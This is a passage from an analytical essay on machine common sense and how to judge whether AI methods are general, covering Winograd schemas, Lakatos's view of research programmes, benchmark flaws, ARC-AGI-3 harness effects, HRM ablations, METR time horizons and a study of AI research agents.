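The layers probably made the difference. Computers had become faster since 1979, but Brooks's robots ran on modest processors and moved at a reasonable speed through rooms that nobody had specially prepared. Part of the difficulty had moved to the designer, who had to decide what each layer should respond to and which should take priority. This was why Dreyfus said that such robots only avoided the problem of relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, was more sympathetic and thought they were a step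 in the right direction.

In his 1991 paper "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?", the cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked whether more steps of that kind would lead to thought. He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour might not need thought, but objected that some activities depend on information that isn't available to the senses. A person may take precautions against a danger that hasn't appeared, or predict what somebody else will do. Following a new recipe means applying instructions given from another person's point of view. Even wrapping a parcel may require working out in advance how much paper to cut.

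Kirsh thought these activities need concepts, which are representations that a creature can use when the thing they represent is absent and can apply to many different tasks. Herbert reacted to can-shaped objects, but it couldn't consider whether there were cans in the next building or remember that yesterday's cans had been full.

Brooks argued that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move, because evolution took vastly longer to produce insects than to get from apes to people who do mathematics. But the time evolution took is poor evidence of how hard each part will be to engineer. It also doesn't show that reasoning consists of more layers of the same kind, which Kirsh doubted.

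Later events mostly support Kirsh. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, had a great success in 2002 with the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that got around largely by bumping into things, spiralling and following walls. In 2015 the company introduced a version that used a camera to build a map of the home, so it could clean a whole floor in order and return to places it had missed. Even vacuuming went better with a model of the world. Brooks had shown that robots could do much more without such a model than most researchers believed, which was a valuable discovery, but it wasn't a route to general intelligence.

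### A test that was supposed to need common sense

None of these projects had a good way to measure common sense. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one, based on Terry Winograd's 1972 example about the councilmen, the demonstrators and the permit. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped create the test.

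A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large]." "It" refers to the suitcase if the word is "small" and to the trophy if the word is "large." The tester chooses one of the two sentences at random, so a trick that gives the same answer to both, such as always choosing the nearest noun, is right half the time.

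The sentences also had to be natural, and word associations couldn't give away the answer. The test's makers ruled out a sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. Good schemas were hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

People do well on them. In an experiment cited in *Experience and Prediction* (Isaak and Michael, 2023), adults averaged 92 percent overall but only 45 percent on some sentences.

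The only competition took place in 2016. Its first round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly from books and newspapers, because these were easier to collect than schemas. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58 percent. If each question had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eight, and it's more likely than not that at least one of six such guessers would. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) reports that the software company Nuance had offered $25,000 for a system close to human accuracy, but withdrew the prize in 2018 because no system had come near.

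Most of the entries used hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The difficulty lay in preparing the problems for the reasoning procedure, as another symbolic program shows. Its procedure solved 84 percent of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software did the translating. The higher score therefore depended partly on work that a person had done.

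### What changed in 2019

In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues used a language model to score 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1 percent.

Much of this improvement came from training on similar questions. BERT, the model that Kocijan's group used, scored about 60 percent when another team tested it without that training. The 90.1 percent came from a stronger model that had also trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 questions that people were paid to write in imitation of the originals. But in 2020 GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 88.3 percent without this extra training. Training on enough ordinary text could therefore produce most of the improvement.

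Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless concluded, for several reasons, that programs had beaten the test without achieving common sense. About 14 percent of the 273 sentences turned out to be solvable by word association. In "I have to get it repaired", for example, "it" is more likely to be a roof than a fallen tree. These sentences alone can't explain much of the programs' success, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57 percent. But other researchers found that scores fell considerably when they removed such clues and used stricter rules, such as giving credit only when a program got both sentences of a pair right.

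Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it, and they made silly mistakes elsewhere. A system could learn to interpret pronouns using the fact that large things don't fit into small ones, and still be unable to use that fact to plan how to pack a box. Kocijan and colleagues thought their deeper mistake had been to assume that machines must use common sense to interpret pronouns because people do.

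People raised this objection before any system succeeded, though it may look like moving the goalposts, especially since Gary Marcus was a co-author. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Others suggested requiring explanations, but the test's makers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark them.

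Something similar happened with WinoGrande. Its designers used software to remove questions that were too easy for models of the time, hoping the rest would need real common sense. Within about two years, a model trained on the questions scored 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. Models without that training, such as Chinchilla, scored lower.

### Common sense in 2025 and 2026

Some of the objections from 2022 no longer apply. Current language models usually explain their answers to Winograd schemas well and can give sensible advice about packing a suitcase. They are also much better at answering questions written after they were trained. The remaining doubts are mostly about how reliable the models are.

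In *WinoWhat* (2025), Ine Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande questions without changing their meaning. Every model they tested did worse on the new versions, and memorising the originals didn't seem to be the main reason. The models were openly available and weaker than the best commercial ones, but the result suggests that part of a high score can depend on wording.

The best models have improved quickly on SimpleBench, a set of about 200 questions that look like puzzles but mainly require noticing something obvious. The best model scored about 42 percent in autumn 2024 and about 76 percent a year later, while a small group of people averaged about 84 percent. Models have become considerably stronger since then, so the gap between models and people may well have closed.

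Odd failures still turned up in 2026. In February a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several well-known models recommended walking, although others recommended driving because the car had to come too. Dennett's first robot made the opposite mistake, failing to account for something that would come along. Mistakes that become famous usually disappear from later models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those models handle such problems better in general or were just trained on the example.

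Kocijan and colleagues suggested using longer tasks with less tidy measures of success. In 2025 Anthropic tried something like this by letting its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. In a second trial later that year, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had installed newer models by then, but it had also provided better tools and required fixed procedures for checking prices. Some of the common sense behind the improvement may therefore have come from the people who wrote the procedures.

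These models have far more common sense than Cyc ever showed, and they got it without anyone writing it down. But they still miss things that most people would notice, and nobody can yet say in advance what they will miss.

### What an observer could have known

The table applies the five questions to each cure with the evidence available at the time.

| Cure and date | Flaw stated first? | Acts on it? | Where did the difficulty go? | Did it cause the gain? | Wider tasks? |
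|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscription, 1986 | Yes | Not as it stood | To choosing which story to prefer | No gain to explain | Failed with three actions |
| Successor-state axioms, 1991 | Yes | Yes, in logic | To listing facts and causes | Yes | Only where someone can list them |
| Cyc, 1995 | Yes | Partly | To contexts and slow reasoning | Unclear | No sign of teaching itself |
| Brooks's robots, 1991 | Yes | Avoids it | To designing the layers | Probably | Moving and fetching only |
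| Language models on Winograd schemas, 2020 | Yes | Probably | To the choice of training text | Yes | Many language tasks |

In all four cases, someone had stated the flaw before anyone proposed the cure, so checking for this would not have separated the good cures from the bad. The check is mainly useful for catching inventors who define the problem after seeing what their program can do, and these researchers were honest enough not to do that.

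Asking which part of the problem people still had to solve by hand would have been more useful, and the answer was easy to find. In Reiter's, Lenat's and Brooks's methods, a person still decided what was relevant, by listing causes, dividing knowledge into contexts and designing layers respectively. That was a good reason in the early 1990s not to become more confident about AGI, even though Reiter's solution was correct and Brooks's robots worked.

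Language models were different because people no longer made most of those decisions. The gains also extended beyond resolving pronouns. BERT had set records on eleven language tasks in 2018, and GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic with the same weights it used for pronouns. An observer in 2020 should have noticed that language models had a better record than any earlier cure for the lack of common sense. Inferring from the Winograd scores alone that machines had common sense would have been a mistake, but dismissing language models because the test was easier than its makers had thought would have been a bigger one.

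## What evidence shows that a method is general

Language models passed the Winograd test, but its creators weren't convinced that the models had common sense, so a high score on a test isn't enough to show that a method is general. A method's supporters can also point to predictions that came true, experiments that identify which component produced a result, or long tasks that a system completed. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, and different kinds sometimes support different conclusions about the same system.

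### Predicting something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged scientific ideas by their predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he was radically revising Karl Popper's criterion for what counts as science, which was roughly that a theory must be open to refutation. Lakatos thought this was too simple, because scientists rarely abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it. They usually keep its core and change something else. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he counts a new theory as scientific only if it leads to the discovery of facts that its predecessor gave no reason to expect. A research programme, his term for a series of theories with the same core, is progressive if its changes keep predicting new facts and some of these are confirmed, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures.

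In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path predicted by Newton's theory. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. Both explanations were reasonable when he proposed them, and astronomers learned which was right only by looking for the planets.

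In 1992 Dreyfus called symbolic AI a perfect example of a degenerating research programme, because after early successes in limited domains it kept failing at problems such as understanding children's stories. He quoted Minsky, who had once said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but told a reporter in 1982 that it was one of the hardest science had ever taken on.

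Dreyfus wrote mostly about symbolic AI's stagnation, but it does badly on prediction too. Lenat admitted that programs tend to slow down as they acquire more facts, and he proposed adding more knowledge about which facts to use. If searches were still too slow, his team would work out what further knowledge people relied on and add that. Researchers could give this answer after any failure, so it predicted very little. Newell and Simon even said the main evidence for their hypothesis was negative, namely that nobody had a specific rival explanation of intelligence. That evidence became much weaker once neural networks offered one.

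Lenat did make a testable prediction when he forecast that Cyc would begin to teach itself, and he gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus staked his own verdict on the outcome. He conceded that people could dismiss the verdict as a report on passing fashion unless he could defend his belief that Lenat's project was doomed. Cyc never began to teach itself as Lenat had forecast, which gave Dreyfus's verdict the support it had lacked in 1992.

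Deep learning has a much better record, at least recently. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had accurately predicted the model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted, from somewhat larger models, how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. This is the kind of success Lakatos wanted, because anyone who expected the curve to flatten would have predicted a different result. Predictions about whole jobs have been less accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still needed radiologists ten years later.

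One objection to Lakatos is that his standard can be applied clearly only in hindsight. Someone who applied it in 1970, or even in 2005, would probably have called neural networks a degenerating programme. Bao and colleagues note that most machine learning researchers didn't anticipate the change that followed. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued against Lakatos that if a programme can recover after decades, calling it degenerating doesn't mean anyone should stop working on it.

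Lakatos largely accepted this. He thought people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme if they were open about its record, and that funders could reasonably refuse to pay for it. His standard is therefore better for deciding what to believe now than what to work on. It also works better when people write down their predictions in advance, since almost any result can look expected after it has happened.

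### How researchers came to rely on shared tests

AI researchers didn't always compare programs by their scores. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with senior language researchers who remembered "patient money" from the military research agency DARPA that didn't require results. Researchers showed what a program could do in small demonstrations, which succeeded if the audience had never seen a machine do that before. This encouraged the first-step fallacy, because the people who wrote the program also chose the examples.

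DARPA later made its researchers compete on common tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this policy with helping to move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. It says the kind of benchmark that resulted has four parts: something to predict, data split into training and evaluation sets, a scoring method, and a public ranking. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, also let people compare learning programs on the same data by putting a collection of datasets online.

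Shared tests gave unfashionable methods a chance. In the interviews collected by Goldblum and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark people understood changed their minds. He thought this might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Sceptics could dismiss Hinton's general arguments for neural networks more easily than AlexNet's error rate.

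However, the choice of test affects which method wins. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking had turned AI research into a monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument that several established methods faded rapidly after about 2014, partly because the usual tests rewarded accuracy above everything else. Deep learning can reliably become more accurate with more computing and data, and many of its rivals couldn't.

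Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) that the rise of one type of model reinforces itself, because it changes how researchers evaluate the others. As deep learning spread, researchers paid more attention to tests in which data and computing power were plentiful. That preference involves social values as well as technical ones, because it favours organisations that can afford large computers and collect a lot of personal data. If researchers had cared more about learning from little data, or about being able to check a program's reasoning, they might have ranked the same methods differently.

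Deep learning didn't win arbitrarily, since none of the methods it replaced could hold a conversation, however they were scored. But a low place on today's rankings is weak evidence against a new method designed for some other purpose. A small lead is weak evidence whatever the method was designed for. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about how the field judges ideas, a model's superiority often depends more on the choice of test than on the method, and chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported gains.

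A benchmark may also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. A system solves a problem if its code changes pass a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the tests might score only 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean either that a model was better at programming or that it had memorized more of the answers.

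### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what their actions do and what the goal is. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with this human baseline, so it gets little credit for reaching the goal by trying everything.

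ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

OpenAI had looked into the benchmark because its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. It blamed much of the low score on the harness, the software that passed the model's moves to the game and recorded them. Sol writes private reasoning before each move, which the harness discarded after every action. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Sol still had its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary,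 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

Independent tests of OpenAI's next model support the company's explanation, even though OpenAI had an interest in making its model look better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on private games. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its best score was 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's system for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing long histories. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

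The best scores in the two harnesses came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the amount of reasoning. Reasoning hardly mattered in the other harness, where Astra scored 96.7 percent even with it turned off, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

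Astra's 62.7 percent score measures how well it learns a game under the same simple conditions as every other company's model, when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Its 99.9 percent score measures how well it learns with the memory OpenAI designed for it. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

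Many reports, including one by TNW, as it later admitted, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The mismatch exaggerated the progress between the two models, but a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in a few months is still an enormous improvement.

ARC Prize also compared how many actions AI and people used, which is more informative than either score. ARC Prize thinks that efficient learning is what LLMs lack, and before releasing the games it expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it eventually succeeded. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize deserves credit for reporting that its prediction failed.

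Astra's efficiency is limited evidence that its method is general, though. ARC Prize counts the actions taken in a game, not the computation between them, and each full run cost more than $17,000. The games have fixed rules and definite endings. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a developer has trained a model on similar games. ARC Prize said when it released the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

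### Finding the component that did the work

A score can be accurate and people can still credit the wrong part of the system for it. The clearest recent example is a small network that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented as an alternative to LLMs. The design, HRM for short, imitates the way the brain supposedly combines slow planning with fast detailed work. It has a fast module with state z_L and a slow module with state z_H, and it works on a puzzle x like this:

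z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

The fast module works on the details while the plan stays fixed. The slow module then revises the plan, and the fast module starts again. After a few rounds, HRM produces an answer. An outer loop can then send the network's state back through the whole process to improve the answer, until the network signals to stop.

HRM had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about a thousand puzzles. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of grid puzzles, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They also reported that it solved nearly all of the very hard Sudoku puzzles they gave it, while the language models they tested solved none. They attributed HRM's ability mainly to its two modules and described the model as a step towards general-purpose reasoning.

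ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first checked HRM's score on 100 hidden puzzles and found that it solved 32 percent. This was a reasonable confirmation, since chance alone can easily move a score by five points with so few puzzles. HRM scored only 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran ablations, changing or removing one component at a time and retraining the system.

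| Change to HRM | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Comes within about 5 points of HRM |
| The outer loop runs up to twice instead of once | Rises by 13 points |
| The outer loop runs up to eight times instead of once | Doubles |
| Training uses only the 400 evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | Falls from 41 to 31 percent |
| Each puzzle has 300 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Stays close to its maximum |

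The two modules that gave the model its name and publicity made little difference. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, especially during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher, even with only one pass at test time.

The training data mattered just as much for the claim of generality. HRM had trained on the solved examples from the same puzzles it would later face. This was fair, because it never saw the answers to the test questions. But during the test it received only an identification number for each puzzle, not the examples, so it couldn't attempt any puzzle it hadn't trained on. An LLM can read the examples of a new puzzle and try to solve it straight away, so Wang and colleagues had compared two quite different abilities.

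If ARC Prize was right that the two modules are not the main reason for HRM's performance, a simpler network that repeatedly improved its answer should do about as well. A few months later, the Tiny Recursive Model did better. It used a single network with 7 million parameters and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a later study of HRM, also accepts ARC Prize's view of the modules. By Lakatos's standard, the new explanation is better because it led people to expect a result that the old one didn't.

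A researcher from Chollet's company Ndea, which is pursuing its own approach, led the analysis. But ARC Prize published its code, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the experiments.

Ablation is good evidence about what caused a result, though it can mislead when one component makes up for the loss of another. The bigger limitation is that outsiders often can't do it. ARC Prize could test HRM's components because the code was public and each experiment cost little to run, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain Astra without its reasoning training to see what is lost. The best causal evidence is therefore usually about small systems, while most arguments about AGI are about large ones. Changing the harness is a useful exception, because outsiders can do it without retraining the model.

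### Longer tasks

Puzzles and games last minutes or hours, but many human jobs involve projects that take weeks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure progress towards longer work. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which of them an AI system can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The odds of success on a task that takes people time t are roughly

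(h / t)^β

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, so the system succeeds 80 percent of the time, but on a 16-hour task it succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The horizon is the time people need. It doesn't mean that the system can work for four hours without help.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released about two and a half years later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails to find the task length at which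 it fails half the time. Long tasks are expensive to create because a skilled person has to spend days doing each one.

These results are strong evidence that LLMs have not stalled, but weaker evidence of generality. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and results that a computer can check, whereas people often have to decide what the goal should be and whether they have reached it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One question was about the personalities that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the original papers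 then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons not to use ordinary anonymous review. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

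The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were sensible and similar to ones the human researchers had started with, but they gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

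The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". Papert accused Dreyfus of the same mistake.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised most. But the reviews mixed serious problems with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually responded by adding qualifications to the paper instead of changing the research, though neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. This looks rather like Dreyfus's problem of relevance, because the agents had the information they needed but didn't recognise which parts of it should have made them start again.

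The study is small, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several leaders of the project were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself uncontrollably. A fault in the harness also forced the agents to restart their sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other. To check whether the harness had caused the agents' mistakes, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found better data.

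Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve of their co-authors to predict the results. The median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Without those written predictions, people could easily have claimed afterwards that everyone knew the engineering would be the easy part.

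### What each view can absorb

A result helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Most results so far can be explained by several views.

| Result | Barrier of principle | Untried methods | Scale | Missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI predicts GPT-4's loss | Can absorb it | No prediction | Expected it | Can absorb it |
| Astra learns games in fewer actions than people | Can absorb it | No prediction | Fits well | Counts against ARC Prize's forecast |
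| Time horizons keep growing | Can absorb it | No prediction | Fits well | Harder to absorb each year |
| Agents fail at open-ended research | Expected it | Fits, but weakly | Can absorb it for now | Expected it |

People with different views could all claim Astra's game notes as evidence. According to ARC Prize, Astra described each game in a compact algebraic shorthand that recorded the objects, the rules and its plans. Marcus could call this symbolic reasoning, and LeCun could say that Astra needed a model of its world. Supporters of scale could answer that nobody built either into Astra. All three descriptions may be accurate, so the notes do very little to settle the argument.

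The number of actions Astra needed is more useful evidence, because ARC Prize had said in advance what it expected. The result should lower confidence that LLM-based systems cannot learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. It is weaker evidence against Dreyfus's view, since he already accepted that a program could master a game whose rules define success. It is also weak evidence against LeCun's view, because moving shapes on a grid is much easier than handling dishes.

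The research agents are the best evidence against the case for scale. They did the technical work well but misjudged what mattered, as both Dreyfus's followers and the critics of LLMs would have expected. Supporters of scale can reply that Kirgis and colleagues tested the models of mid-2026, and that an earlier version of the same agents, with reasoning turned off, did even worse. That is a reasonable answer to one study, but it would be much less convincing if new models kept abandoning good ideas too early while their time horizons doubled several more times. If the failures disappeared in larger models that learned in the same way, the critics would have to give up much of their argument.

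Even continued failure wouldn't show whether the agents lacked an ingredient or faced a barrier in principle. To tell which, someone would have to add the proposed ingredient, keep everything else the same, and test whether the agents' judgement improved.

This evidence barely affects the view that untried methods have not yet failed, which is a weakness of that view. It predicts only that some better method exists, so no result from today's systems can count against it. There is nothing to test until somebody proposes a particular method, and HRM shows that even a confirmed high score may have little to do with the new idea.
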